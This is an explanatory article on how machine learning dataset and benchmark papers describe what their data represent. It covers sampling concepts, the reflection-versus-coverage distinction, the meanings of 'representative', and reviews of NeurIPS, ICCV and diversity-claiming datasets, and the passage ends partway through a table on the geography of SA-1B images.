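# How machine learning papers report whom and what their data represent

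## What it means for data to represent a target population

Machine learning researchers build models, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. They gather the examples into datasets, train a model on some of them and test it on others. A benchmark is a dataset, with an agreed scoring method, that many research groups use as a common test. The conclusions in machine learning papers nearly always go beyond the data. A team that tests a model on scans from one hospital wants to know how it will perform on next year's patients, and usually on patients in other hospitals too. The scans are a sample from a larger group, and how far the team's conclusion holds depends on what that group is and how the scans were drawn from it.

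In 1895 Anders Nicolai Kiaer, director of Norway's statistical office, proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a carefully chosen part of a population could stand in for a full count. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous, as Chasalow and Levy recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021). Survey research adopted Kiaer's idea, and most of the terms for describing a sample come from that field.

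### The Portuguese hate-speech detector

*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical developer who builds a model to flag hate speech in Portuguese and intends to release it everywhere people speak the language. The developer tests the model on posts scraped from the web, meaning that a program copied text from public pages in bulk.

The **target population** is the full set of people, items or situations to which researchers want their conclusion to apply. For the detector, it includes Portuguese posts from Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique, and from Portuguese speakers in countries such as Venezuela, Guyana and the United States. The developer must also choose whether the unit is a post, an account or a user. Vicente (2023), in *Sampling Twitter users for social science research*, treats these as separate populations, since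 one person can run several accounts and several employees can share one. Some users write far more than others, so a sample of posts contains more of theirs, and the error rate per post can differ a good deal from the error rate per person.

The **sampling frame** is the source from which researchers draw their data. A perfect frame, in Vicente's account, lists every unit of the target population once and contains nothing else. A web scrape falls well short of this because it reaches only public pages, and Bergman and colleagues expect its text to come overwhelmingly from wealthier people with internet access. Telephone surveys also miss people, but the gap is easier to measure. Greenleaf, Diakabana and Lau (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, put mobile phone ownership in 2024 at 66% in Malawi and 87% in Lesotho, so a mobile phone survey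 could not reach about a third of Malawians unless an owner passed them the phone.

The **sample** is the units that the researchers end up with, and its **composition** is the count or share of each kind of unit in it. Bergman and colleagues predict that a sample of scraped Portuguese posts would come mostly from Brazil, with perhaps too few posts from Angola and Mozambique to support any statistic.

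In **probability sampling**, every unit in the frame has a known chance, above zero, of entering the sample. The chances need not be equal, as Chasalow and Levy point out, because researchers can use known chances to weight the sample. If the developer had a complete list of posts and drew one in 1,000 from Brazil but one in 10 from Angola, each Brazilian post in the sample would count for 1,000 posts in any overall figure and each Angolan post for 10. The weighted figure would then be right on average.

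**Convenience sampling** means using data because they are easy to obtain, with no rule linking them to the target population. The web scrape is an example. According to *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, a review article published by Statistics Canada, the problem is that nobody knows how units came to be included, and researchers cannot correct the resulting bias from the sample alone. Lopsidedness alone is not the problem, since the probability sample just described is lopsided too. If 40 of 1,000 scraped posts come from Angola, the developer cannot tell from those posts whether Angolans write 1%, 4% or 10% of all Portuguese posts. That takes outside information, such as a platform's own counts by country.

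Drawing at random from the scrape does not help either, because 1,000 posts drawn from ten million scraped ones are a probability sample of the scrape but still a convenience sample of what people write in Portuguese. This situation is common. Bergman and colleagues read 32 papers from the 2022 dataset track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found that 34% built on or combined existing datasets and 31% collected data from the web.

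### Reflection and coverage

People use "representative" to describe quite different properties of a sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish eight usages of the word and recommend that authors replace it with concepts they can measure. Two of those concepts, reflection and coverage, can conflict. A sample has **reflection** when it has the same proportions as the population, and **coverage** when it contains every relevant kind of case, whatever the proportions.

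One dataset can have the first property and lack the second. Suppose that all the posts the detector will be used on come from four countries, and that it performs much better on Brazilian posts than on African ones. The developer can label only 20 posts.

| Origin of post | Share of target population | Posts in sample A | Posts in sample B | Detector's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 90% | 18 | 5 | 95% |
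| Portugal | 8% | 2 | 5 | 80% |
| Angola | 1% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Mozambique | 1% | 0 | 5 | 50% |

Sample A matches the population's proportions as closely as 20 posts can, but it leaves out two countries. Sample B covers all four in proportions far from the population's. The detector classifies 92.9% of posts in the whole population correctly. Its average accuracy would be 93.5% on samples built like A and 69% on samples built like B. Samples like B would therefore give a poor estimate of overall accuracy, but they would reveal the detector's failure in Angola and Mozambique, which A cannot detect.

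The choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to estimate average performance needs reflection, or else known population shares with which to reweight a sample like B. (Weighting B's four accuracies by the shares in the table gives 92.9% again.) Someone who wants to find failures before release, the purpose Bergman and colleagues have in mind for test sets, needs coverage. A proportional sample would have to be much larger to find such failures reliably. Among 1,000 posts in the population's proportions, only 10 would be Angolan, and an accuracy of 50% measured on 10 posts has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 100 Angolan posts, which means about 10,000 posts in all.

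A dataset with equal numbers of examples from each country can still miss kinds of case that matter within a country. The word "bicha" means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil, so a detector that has learned only Brazilian usage may flag a Lisbon commuter who complains about waiting for a bus. Bergman and colleagues imagine that experts find ten times as many distinct hateful expressions in the Portuguese of Portugal as in that of Brazil. The test set might then need ten times as many hateful examples from Portugal, although Portugal has far fewer speakers. Giving extra weight to the few existing examples would not help, since weighting in effect copies them and adds no new expressions.

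Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring reflection by a distance between the distribution of the sample and that of the population. The simplest such distance is the share of the sample that would have to change category for the two to match, which is 2% for sample A and 65% for sample B. For coverage, they suggest measures of diversity such as Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. With natural logarithms, A has an entropy of 0.33 and B has 1.39, the highest possible value for four categories. Entropy is an imperfect measure of coverage, because a sample split evenly among three countries, with the fourth missing, has an entropy of 1.10, while a sample with 17 posts from Brazil and one from each of the other three has only 0.59.

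Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the trade-off on US Census Bureau data about 195,665 Californians by training models to predict income from samples of 31,306 people. When the sample kept the population's shares by age, sex and race, the model's mean squared error on other Californians was 0.7915, almost the same as the 0.7912 of a model trained on five times as many people. When the sample favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, the error rose to 0.8321, but a measure of how far predicted incomes differed between White people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data, fell from 0.240 to 0.164. The two kinds of sample therefore served different aims, though the experiment concerns training data, and a smaller gap between groups does not by itself mean better predictions for the smaller group.

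A claim that a sample reflects the population also covers only the characteristics that someone has checked. Sample A matches the population by country but may be far off by age, topic or income. Chasalow and Levy explain that no sample can match the population on every characteristic and every combination of them. An author who calls a sample representative therefore needs to say which characteristics were compared.

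### Tests with no people in them

The same questions arise when the data are exam questions or programming exercises. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats the items of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, the **task space**. Its example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the people who set it choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark of past AIME problems is a convenience sample of mathematics problems, and a high score on it is weak evidence about performance on problems with large or awkward numbers.

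*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction statistically. It separates benchmark accuracy, the performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 160 of 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. If those 200 questions are a random draw from a large set of similar questions, its generalized accuracy is 80% give or take about 5.5 percentage points. NIST evaluated 22 language models and found pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The wider margin accounts only for chance in a random draw, not for a lopsided source such as the AIME papers, so benchmark developers still have to explain where the questions came from.

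### Five items to report

Readers need five pieces of information to judge what a dataset represents. The table illustrates each with a sentence from an imagined paper on the Portuguese detector.

| Reporting item | A sentence that meets it |
|---|---|
| Population named | "We estimate accuracy on public posts written in Portuguese in Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique during 2025." |
| Source and selection rule given | "From the archives of two social networks we drew 500 posts per country at random, after removing reposts." |
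| Composition counted | "Of the 2,000 posts, 212 are hateful: 61 from Brazil, 74 from Portugal, 40 from Angola and 37 from Mozambique." |
| Match to the population checked | "By the networks' own counts Brazil produces 90% of these posts, against 25% of our sample, so we weight the overall score." |
| Limits stated | "We collected no private messages and no posts from other countries, and we draw no conclusions about either." |

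The five items have no official standing, but survey research has long had similar rules. The *Disclosure Standards* of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) require members to describe the population under study, the sampling frame and selection method, the sample sizes, the weighting and the limitations. Researchers who did not weight their data must say so. The rules, revised in June 2026, also apply to studies of blog posts or social media feeds, so they would need little change to cover the Portuguese detector.

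An author can meet all five items with a poor sample, because the items concern what readers learn about the data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote one team that admitted recruiting a convenience sample at its own university, which skewed towards student ages and was largely white and Asian. The admission lets readers decide where the results apply, though it does not improve the data. By contrast, a paper that describes its data only as "a diverse collection of Portuguese posts from the web" gives a vague source and meets none of the items.

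### Dataset tracks and reviews of papers

Much of the evidence on reporting comes from dataset papers, which introduce a new dataset or benchmark. Some conferences have a separate track for them. The best known is at NeurIPS, which in 2026 renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track. NeurIPS now asks authors to explain which claims a dataset should support, under what assumptions those claims hold and what limits them. Authors often answer such questions in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's purpose, composition, collection and limits.

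A review here is a study in which researchers read many papers and record what each one reports. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles at six conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". A language model then screened these on three criteria, which left 522. In a check on 50 articles, its decisions scored 84% against human ones on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped articles. Then 29 experts read the 522 and kept 445. These articles are themselves a sample, with conference proceedings as the sampling frame, and the keyword search may have missed papers that describe their benchmark as a "test suite".

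The reviewers then coded each paper by answering a fixed list of questions, the codebook, from set options. The wording of a code can change the count. Among the 32 NeurIPS papers, Bergman and colleagues found that three explicitly considered groups of people in building the dataset, but two (6%) attempted to sample by group.

Two people can also code the same paper differently. To measure this, Bean and colleagues had reviewers code 46 randomly chosen papers twice and calculated the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects raw agreement for agreement by luck:

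κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the share of papers on which two coders agree and k is the number of options. Coders who pick at random get 0 on average, and coders who always agree get 1. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers for a question with two options and about 64% for a question with four. A difference of a few percentage points between two findings of such a review is therefore weak evidence. Agreement between coders also doesn't measure what the papers leave out. A team that compared its sample with census figures but didn't report it gets the same code as a team that made no comparison.

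## How dataset papers at NeurIPS and ICCV use the word representative

Authors who call a dataset "representative" may mean reflection, coverage or something vaguer. To find out which of these meanings machine learning authors use, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the papers that introduced new datasets in 2021 in the NeurIPS dataset track and at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), and recorded how each team described what its data represent.

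### How the word acquired its meanings

"Representative" was ambiguous from the start. In 1897, two years after proposing sampling to the International Statistical Institute, Kiaer described two samples. For one, he selected people by arbitrary rules, such as the first letter of their surname, so that nobody could favour a particular occupation or class. For the other, surveyors used census figures to decide how many people to take from each rural county, and chose districts to match the country's main industries and geography. They later collected more data where the proportions of occupations were off. Chasalow and Levy point out that an impartial rule justifies the surname sample, whatever it turns out to contain, while the census sample has to match the population, however the surveyors achieved the match.

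Both ideas survived for decades. A 1926 report of the Institute endorsed both random selection and purposive selection, in which researchers pick units whose known averages match the population's. For instance, to estimate the average length of people's right arms, they could measure people whose left arms are close to the known average. Left and right arms correlate very closely, but most pairs of variables do not, and practitioners ran into trouble with the method.

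In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman helped settle the matter in favour of random methods. He defined a representative *method*, which avoided the difficulty of defining a representative sample. Under his definition, a representative method can produce even a deliberately lopsided probability sample. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) disagrees. It argues that representativeness is not a property of a sampling technique, and that a non-random sample can be more representative than a random one.

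Machine learning researchers have added their own meanings of "representative." Some algorithms condense a large dataset into a small "representative" subset, and Chasalow and Levy warn that the word describes only the subset's relation to the original data. The original data may still represent the world poorly. Other researchers call a test set representative when it has equal numbers from each group of users, which is nearly the opposite of matching the population's proportions.

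In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller collected examples of "representative sample" from general, scientific and statistical writing and identified six usages. They accepted the term in scientific work only when the writer also specified the sampling method. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard adopted the six usages and added two they had found in AI papers.

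### The eight usages

In a **bare assertion**, the writer calls the data representative without giving a reason. Chen, Wang and Wang used long Wikipedia passages to build a set of questions whose answers change over time, and described their sample as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information", a claim that no sample of Wikipedia could support. The word "representative" makes such claims sound scientific. Chasalow and Levy give the example of George Gallup, who promoted his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as scientific cross-sections of the public and spoke of random sampling. In the early years, his interviewers found people themselves to fill quotas.

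A **miniature** is a sample that reflects the makeup of the population it comes from. Yu and colleagues, who collected animal photographs for training pose-recognition models, wrote that the number of images per animal family reflects to some extent how common the animals are in the wild. Kiskin and colleagues aimed for **coverage** by including both wild and laboratory-bred mosquitoes in their sound recordings to capture the variety of the species.

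Kruskal and Mosteller called one usage the **absence of selective forces**, meaning that nothing in the collection process favoured some units over others. Assenmacher and colleagues appealed to it when they kept all the comments from a German news source without filtering by topic. Authors more often mention selective forces to admit that they were present. Gilpin gathered chaotic systems, which are equations whose solutions are extremely sensitive to their starting point, and acknowledged that the collection contained only systems that someone had named and published. Asano and colleagues drew images at random from a large uncurated collection. They explained that this removed the bias of a search engine but not the geographic bias, and that leaving out pictures of people added a large bias.

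A "representative" example can be a **typical or ideal** one that stands for its group. Korosteleva and Lee, for example, wrote 12 templates for simple garments, such as skirts, hoodies and jumpsuits, and generated many variations on each. When the word is used with a **reference to sampling**, its meaning depends on a description of how the data were obtained. Logé and colleagues, who built a dataset for measuring social bias in pain management, reported that they took the ten most common first names for each combination of race and gender, leaving out unisex names and names one letter apart. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite these names as an example of the typical or ideal usage, so the categories overlap.

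The two additions are the copycat and no notion. A **copycat** is a synthetic dataset that imitates real data or deliberately departs from them. Yuan and colleagues generated texts about invented people, with a more even balance of genders and nationalities than in the real texts they started from. **No notion** means that a paper gives no indication of what the data represent or what their limits are. In an example from ICCV 2019, which is outside the years of the survey, Uy and colleagues published scans of real indoor objects in 15 common categories without explaining why they chose those categories or what larger set of objects the categories represent.

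### What the counts show

NeurIPS accepted 174 papers in the 2021 track, of which 108 introduced new datasets. ICCV accepted 1,612 papers that year, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard identified 32 of them as dataset papers. One paper can contain several usages of "representative".

| Usage | NeurIPS 2021 (108 papers) | ICCV 2021 (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to sampling | 108 (100%) | 30 (94%) |
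| Coverage | 66 (61.1%) | 27 (84.4%) |
| Absence or presence of selective forces | 41 (38.0%) | 7 (21.9%) |
| Copycat | 18 (16.7%) | 5 (15.6%) |
| Miniature | 15 (13.9%) | 10 (31.3%) |
| Typical or ideal | 14 (13.0%) | 4 (12.5%) |
| Bare assertion | 10 (9.3%) | 2 (6.3%) |
| No notion | 2 (1.9%) | 1 (3.1%) |

Coverage is by far the most common substantive meaning of "representative." Excluding references to sampling and papers with no notion of representativeness, NeurIPS papers used the word in 1.5 ways on average and ICCV papers in 1.7, so the word often has more than one meaning within a paper.

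The coding records wording without testing whether claims are true, and the miniature row also counts disclaimers. Barz and Denzler, who collected images of churches through Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata, wrote that two thirds of their dataset came from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Spain. They warned that this does not match the real distribution of churches across Europe and probably reflects the activity of local Wikipedia communities. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list this as an example of the miniature usage, next to the animal photographs whose proportions supposedly resemble those in the wild. Checking the claim about the animals would take wildlife counts, and the survey did not attempt such a check for any paper. The 13.9% is therefore the share of papers that discuss proportions in some way, and the share whose proportions match a population could be much smaller.

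Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that authors mostly used the selective forces sense of the word to say that their data are *not* representative. The 38.0% for NeurIPS in that row is therefore closer to a count of stated limits than of claims to an unbiased selection, and the row is the most encouraging in the table.

The word "representative" alone does not tell a reader which population is meant. In one of the coded papers, Huang and colleagues measured the brain activity of people at Tufts University to estimate mental workload. They reported that their participants broadly reflect the university's students in age, race and gender, which is a miniature claim. They also acknowledged the limits of their convenience sample. The two statements are compatible because the first is about Tufts students and the second is about people in general.

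Nearly all the papers refer to sampling, including all 108 from NeurIPS, so any account of where the data came from seems to have been enough to qualify. Bergman and colleagues read papers from the following year's track and found that the exact procedure for sampling data to cover a domain was often unclear. Of the five items that readers need, the survey touches on the selection rule and, through the selective-forces row, on limits. It cannot show how many papers name their target population because it has no code for that.

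The coding also raises doubts. Two NeurIPS papers appear under both "reference to sampling" and "no notion", although the second category is by definition for papers that don't address representativeness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard do not report how many people coded each paper or how often the coders agreed. It must have been hard to tell an implicit claim of coverage from a plain description of varied data, and another pair of readers might have reached quite different totals.

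The gap between the conferences in bare assertions rests on two ICCV papers and means little. The gaps in coverage and miniature are larger, at 23 and 17 percentage points. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest that coverage is so popular because researchers remember ImageNet, an image collection that left out much of the world, and because the standard datasheet uses geographic coverage as its example of representativeness. The datasheet can explain only part of the pattern, since coverage was more common at ICCV even though the organisers of the NeurIPS track recommended datasheets to authors.

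### The same word, two different models

The census experiment from the previous section shows why the difference between the two main meanings matters. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used linear regression to predict Californians' log income from nine characteristics, including age, education, hours worked, sex and race. They ran the test five times, each time holding out a different fifth of the Californians.

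For the proportional sample, they divided people into 54 groups (three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories) and drew at random from each group in proportion to its size. The sample also closely matched the population on weekly working hours, which they had not used to form the groups. For a coverage sample, they computed each person's average distance from the most similar people in the data and made the chance of selection rise with that distance. For a second kind of coverage sample, they used a determinantal point process, which favours sets whose members differ most from one another.

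| Training sample | Mean squared error in California | Demographic disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.7915 | 0.2401 |
| Coverage, by density | 0.8321 | 0.1637 |
| Coverage, by determinantal point process | 0.7989 | 0.2144 |

The disparity measure is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of predicted income, so a value of 0.24 means that at some income level, the shares of people predicted to earn less differ by 24 percentage points. Density sampling and proportional sampling differed in both error and disparity by more than chance would easily explain.

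The determinantal sample reduced accuracy much less, but its effect on disparity was small and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Yet it was the more racially varied of the two coverage samples, with an entropy by race of 1.939 against 1.820. So an author who writes "coverage" instead of "representative" still leaves out how the sample was spread and over which characteristics, which affects the result.

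The ranking also changes with the target population. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the Californian models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the density-sampled model had the lower error in 41 of the 50, and its error was about 4% lower on average. Models trained on data from Massachusetts gave a similar result. The proportional sample is therefore better for predicting incomes in California, and the coverage sample is probably better for a model of the whole country, but a researcher could honestly call either sample of Californians representative.

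The experiment uses only a simple linear model and one prediction task, and the size of the effect would surely differ elsewhere. Density sampling helps a minority only if its members lie in sparsely populated regions of the data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite earlier work on image collections in which sampling for variety did not reliably improve the balance of men and women, since the algorithm can treat pictures of men and women as similar. But the ambiguity arises whenever the groups in a population differ in size and the model does not fit them all equally well, however large or small the effect.

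They recommend that authors state the data's purpose and target population, and say whether they aimed for reflection, coverage or typical examples. Authors should also describe the sampling in enough detail for others to repeat it, then measure how well the sample meets that aim. Chasalow and Levy trace the history of the term and reach a similar view, concluding that "representative" can rarely be used without further explanation.

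### Claims in the 2022 track

Bergman and colleagues asked a simpler question about the NeurIPS track one year later: whether its papers made claims about representation or diversity. They drew 20% of the accepted papers at random and added the winner of the track's best paper award, for a total of 32. Four papers made claims about representation and eight about diversity. These groups may overlap, so between 20 and 24 papers made neither claim.

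With so few papers, each share is a rough estimate. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a share p observed in n papers:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 4 papers out of 32, p is 0.125 and the interval runs from 5% to 28%. The usual shortcut, p plus or minus two standard errors, would give about 1% to 24%, but it is unreliable for small counts.

| Finding | Papers out of 32 | Share | 95% interval |
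|---|---|---|---|
| Claim representation | 4 | 12.5% | 5% to 28% |
| Claim diversity | 8 | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Build on or combine existing datasets | 11 | 34% | 20% to 52% |
| Collect data from the web | 10 | 31% | 18% to 49% |
| Attempt to sample by group | 2 | 6% | 2% to 20% |

These intervals treat the 32 papers as a random draw from a very large number of similar papers. They are slightly too wide for the 2022 track alone, because the sample includes a fifth of its papers. For that track, the interval for claims of representation narrows to roughly 5% to 26%. The best paper, which introduced the image collection LAION-5B, was not sampled at random, and Bergman and colleagues cite it as an example of mass web scraping. Without it, the share of papers with web data would be 9 of 31, or 29%. Two of the 32 papers introduced no new dataset. Of the other 30, 4 (13%) claimed representation.

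Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found coverage language in 61.1% of NeurIPS dataset papers from 2021, well above 42%, the top of the interval for diversity claims in 2022. Only three of their 140 papers had no notion of representativeness, while most of the 2022 papers claimed neither representation nor diversity. Chance alone does not explain differences this large. Authors may have changed their habits within a year, but different coding is the more likely explanation. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard counted implicit uses, denials and plain descriptions of sampling, whereas Bergman and colleagues counted claims. The share of dataset papers that discuss representativeness could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly all, depending on what is counted.

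### Later reviews

No later team appears to have applied either scheme to another year of papers, so there is no trend to report for any of the usages. The closest later study is *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), which graded the documentation of 60 datasets from the 2021 to 2023 tracks. Representativeness is one of 18 elements in its scheme, and each element receives a pass or a fail, followed by a higher grade for excellence. The grade shows how well a dataset's creators documented representativeness, but not which meaning of the word they intended.

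Other recent reviewers have also moved from recording claims of representativeness to grading the evidence for them. *BetterBench* (2024) awards benchmarks up to 15 points for representativeness. A benchmark gets nothing if its developers don't mention the subject and 5 points if they mention its importance with little analysis. To get all 15, they must give a detailed account of the sampling procedure, quantitative measures of how much of the population the data cover, and a discussion of biases and limits. Most of the bare assertions from 2021 would earn 5 points at best. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 2 for medical benchmarks and gives a 2 only if developers analyse key features such as patients' age and disease statistically and compare them with the distribution in the target population.

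*BetterBench* rewards measures of coverage, while *Beyond the Leaderboard* rewards a comparison of distributions, which is how one checks reflection. A medical benchmark with equal numbers of common and rare diseases could score well on the *BetterBench* scale without any figures on how common the diseases are, but it would need those figures for full marks on the *Beyond the Leaderboard* scale. In a blog post on its dataset track, NeurIPS lists shared frameworks for assessing coverage and representativeness among the things the track still needs.

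## Datasets presented as diverse: a review of 135

Authors who aim for coverage often call their data "diverse". In their position paper *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets to find out what authors mean by the word and how they support it. They counted reporting habits and argued for changing them. The paper won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

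### How the reviewers chose the datasets

Zhao and colleagues searched the leading conferences in computer vision, language technology, machine learning and AI fairness for papers published up to September 2022. Abstracts had to contain a word beginning with "divers" or "bias", and also "dataset" or "annotation". They kept papers that introduced new data or new annotations, checked by hand that the mention of diversity or bias concerned how the dataset was made, and drew 135 datasets at random from the remaining papers.

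The 135 are therefore a probability sample of datasets advertised in this way. They cannot show how many dataset papers make such claims, because papers without the keywords were excluded, and they don't cover practice since 2022. Authors who advertise diversity probably document it better than others, so documentation rates may be lower for dataset papers in general. The keyword "bias" also brought in papers concerned only with bias. The reviewers mark 33 of these in their tables, which leaves 102 papers whose claims of diversity they could assess.

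Three reviewers independently coded three datasets, discussed their differences, refined the codebook and divided the other 132 datasets among themselves, so only one person judged each of those 132. The reviewers advise dataset authors to report how often annotators agree, but they give no such figure for their own coding. They relied on the body of each paper, so they did not count details that appeared only in an appendix.

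The review sorted the authors' definitions of diversity into five kinds, and one dataset could have several. In 58 datasets, "diverse" referred to the content of the items, such as the objects, viewpoints or languages in them. It referred to where the data came from in 26, to topics or genres in 18, to the people shown or described in 16, and to the people who labelled the data in 2. All five kinds are closer to coverage than to reflection.

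### Weather diversity, step by step

The reviewers' framework comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to turn abstract ideas such as intelligence into numbers. A researcher defines the concept, chooses observable indicators, and tests whether the measurement is reliable and valid. For example, several teams say that their images cover varied weather, but they count it differently.

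| Dataset | Content | Weather categories |
|---|---|---|
| MOTSynth | Computer-generated street scenes with pedestrians | Nine: clear, extra sunny, cloudy, overcast, rainy, thunder, smog, foggy, blizzard |
| GTA5 Crowd Counting | Crowd scenes from a video game | Seven: clear, clouds, rain, foggy, thunder, overcast, extra sunny |
| JHU-CROWD | Photographs of crowds from the web | Three: rain, snow, fog or haze |
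| Ithaca365 | Repeated drives along one 15 km route | Three: snow, rain, sun |

**Defining the concept.** *MOTSynth* (2021) lists nine weather categories and JHU-CROWD has three, but that does not make MOTSynth three times as diverse. Four of the nine are dry weather with more or less cloud. *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Crowd Counting* (2019), the JHU-CROWD paper, uses a narrower concept, weather that degrades the picture from an outdoor surveillance camera. By that definition MOTSynth has five categories and JHU-CROWD still has three, and neither list includes glare from a low sun.

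A list of categories does not show how many images fall into each. *Boosting Adverse Weather Crowd Counting via Multi-queue Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that JHU-CROWD++, an extended version with 4,372 images, has only 3% in rain, 5% in snow and 4% in haze, or about 130, 220 and 175 images. If the other 88% count as one category, the entropy of the four shares is 0.50. The exponential of that entropy is the effective number of categories, which is 1.6 here and would be 4 if all four were equally common. Authors also have to say who assigns the labels and at what point drizzle becomes rain.

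**Testing reliability.** Statistics such as Cohen's kappa measure how much annotators agree, for example on whether a photograph shows haze or fog. In the review, only papers on text datasets reported one. Researchers can also collect the data again by the same method and compare the results. Zhao and colleagues warn that a difference may come from a change in the world and not from a faulty method. For example, a web search for crowd photographs would probably return more snow in January than in July. Agreement is also the wrong goal for some datasets. If a team recruits varied annotators for their different views, a majority vote discards those differences.

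**Testing validity.** Two measures of the same concept should agree, which the reviewers call convergent validity. For example, a researcher could train a model to count people in JHU-CROWD's rainy images, then test it on held-out rainy images from JHU-CROWD and on rainy images from another dataset. Similar errors on both would suggest that the two datasets show much the same kind of rain. The researcher would first have to match the categories, for instance by deciding whether MOTSynth's "thunder" belongs with "rainy".

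Discriminant validity means that measures of unrelated things should also be unrelated. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a set of questions about images in which a model could answer "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" and usually be right without looking at the image. Similarly, if nearly all the snowy photographs in a dataset showed small crowds, a model could estimate the size of a crowd from the snow.

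### What the authors reported

The table gives the main counts, with 95% intervals from Wilson's formula.

| Finding | Share | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors justify the need for diverse data | 52.9% | 54 of 102 | 43% to 62% |
| The dataset is the paper's main contribution | 29.6% | 40 of 135 | 23% to 38% |
| Place, time or collector missing, for data sampled in the real world | 61.9% | 13 of 21 | 41% to 79% |
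| Authors do not discuss drawbacks of their collection method | 74.8% | 101 of 135 | 67% to 81% |
| Authors describe quality control | 56.3% | 76 of 135 | 48% to 64% |
| Authors offer a new model's performance as evidence | 48.5% | Base not stated | |

Zhao and colleagues report most of these results only as percentages, and two of them, 52.9% and 48.5%, cannot be shares of 135 datasets. The 52.9% matches 54 of the 102 datasets with a diversity claim, but the 48.5% has no obvious base. Zhao and colleagues also count 21 datasets sampled in the real world in one place and 20 in their table of collection methods. These discrepancies are small and do not change the conclusion that a large share of authors leave out basic information.

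The 52.9% counts authors who explain *why* they want diversity. The reviewers present it as evidence that authors lack concrete definitions, although they coded definitions separately. In their tables, JHU-CROWD has a concrete definition but no justification, while MOTSynth has a justification but no concrete definition. Both negative codes are debatable, since the JHU-CROWD team did explain that outdoor cameras regularly face rain, snow and haze, and the MOTSynth team did list its nine weather types, though in an appendix. Because each dataset had only one coder, nobody can tell how many other codes a second reader would have changed.

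The finding on drawbacks is probably the most serious for anyone who wants to know what a dataset represents. Creators had scraped the web for 47 of the datasets and reused existing data for 47, with some overlap, and both methods carry over the gaps in a source that someone else made. Web searches, for instance, tend to return the most typical pictures of a thing. Creators can acknowledge such limits briefly. Those who made iNat2021, a collection of wildlife photographs, included only species that enough people had observed enough times in one year, and they admitted that their threshold was arbitrary.

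Lack of space explains part of the pattern, since 95 of the 135 papers present a new model, task or algorithm along with the dataset. But one sentence is enough to say where and when a team recorded its data, and that information was incomplete for 13 of the 21 datasets sampled in the real world.

Nearly half the authors used the performance of a new model to support their claims. The abstract of *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), for example, describes 100,000 street images with varied weather and light, and cites good results on other traffic sign datasets as confirmation that the dataset's diversity is useful. Those results could come from the number of images alone, and a reader cannot learn from them how many images show fog. In AIhub's *Interview with Jerone Andrews* (2024), Andrews, a co-author of the review, says that a new dataset may also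 raise scores because it contains misleading regularities that a model can exploit.

### The Segment Anything dataset

Zhao and colleagues applied their framework to SA-1B, a dataset that Meta released in 2023. They chose it partly because its documentation is good. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov and colleagues, 2023) describes 11 million photographs with 1.1 billion masks, which are outlines of objects or parts of objects. A model drew the released masks, and Kirillov's team used the dataset to train a system that can outline anything in a picture.

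The datasheet claims more geographic diversity than earlier datasets had. The Meta team measured this by the country of each photograph and by that country's income level in World Bank statistics. It also measured the variety of objects in three ways:

- the number of masks per image, about 100 on average;
- the size of a mask, which is the square root of its area divided by the area of the image;
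- the complexity of its shape, which is 1 minus the mask's area divided by the area of its convex hull, the smallest outline around it with no dents. A disc scores 0, and a crescent that fills half of its hull scores 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues praise these indicators as clear, and a reader can use them to test the geographic claim against COCO and Open Images, two earlier image collections. The entropy rows in the table are calculated from the team's published shares.

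| Share of images | SA-1B | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 36.2% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 49.8% | 34.2% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| North America | 7.7% | 48.3% | 42.8% |
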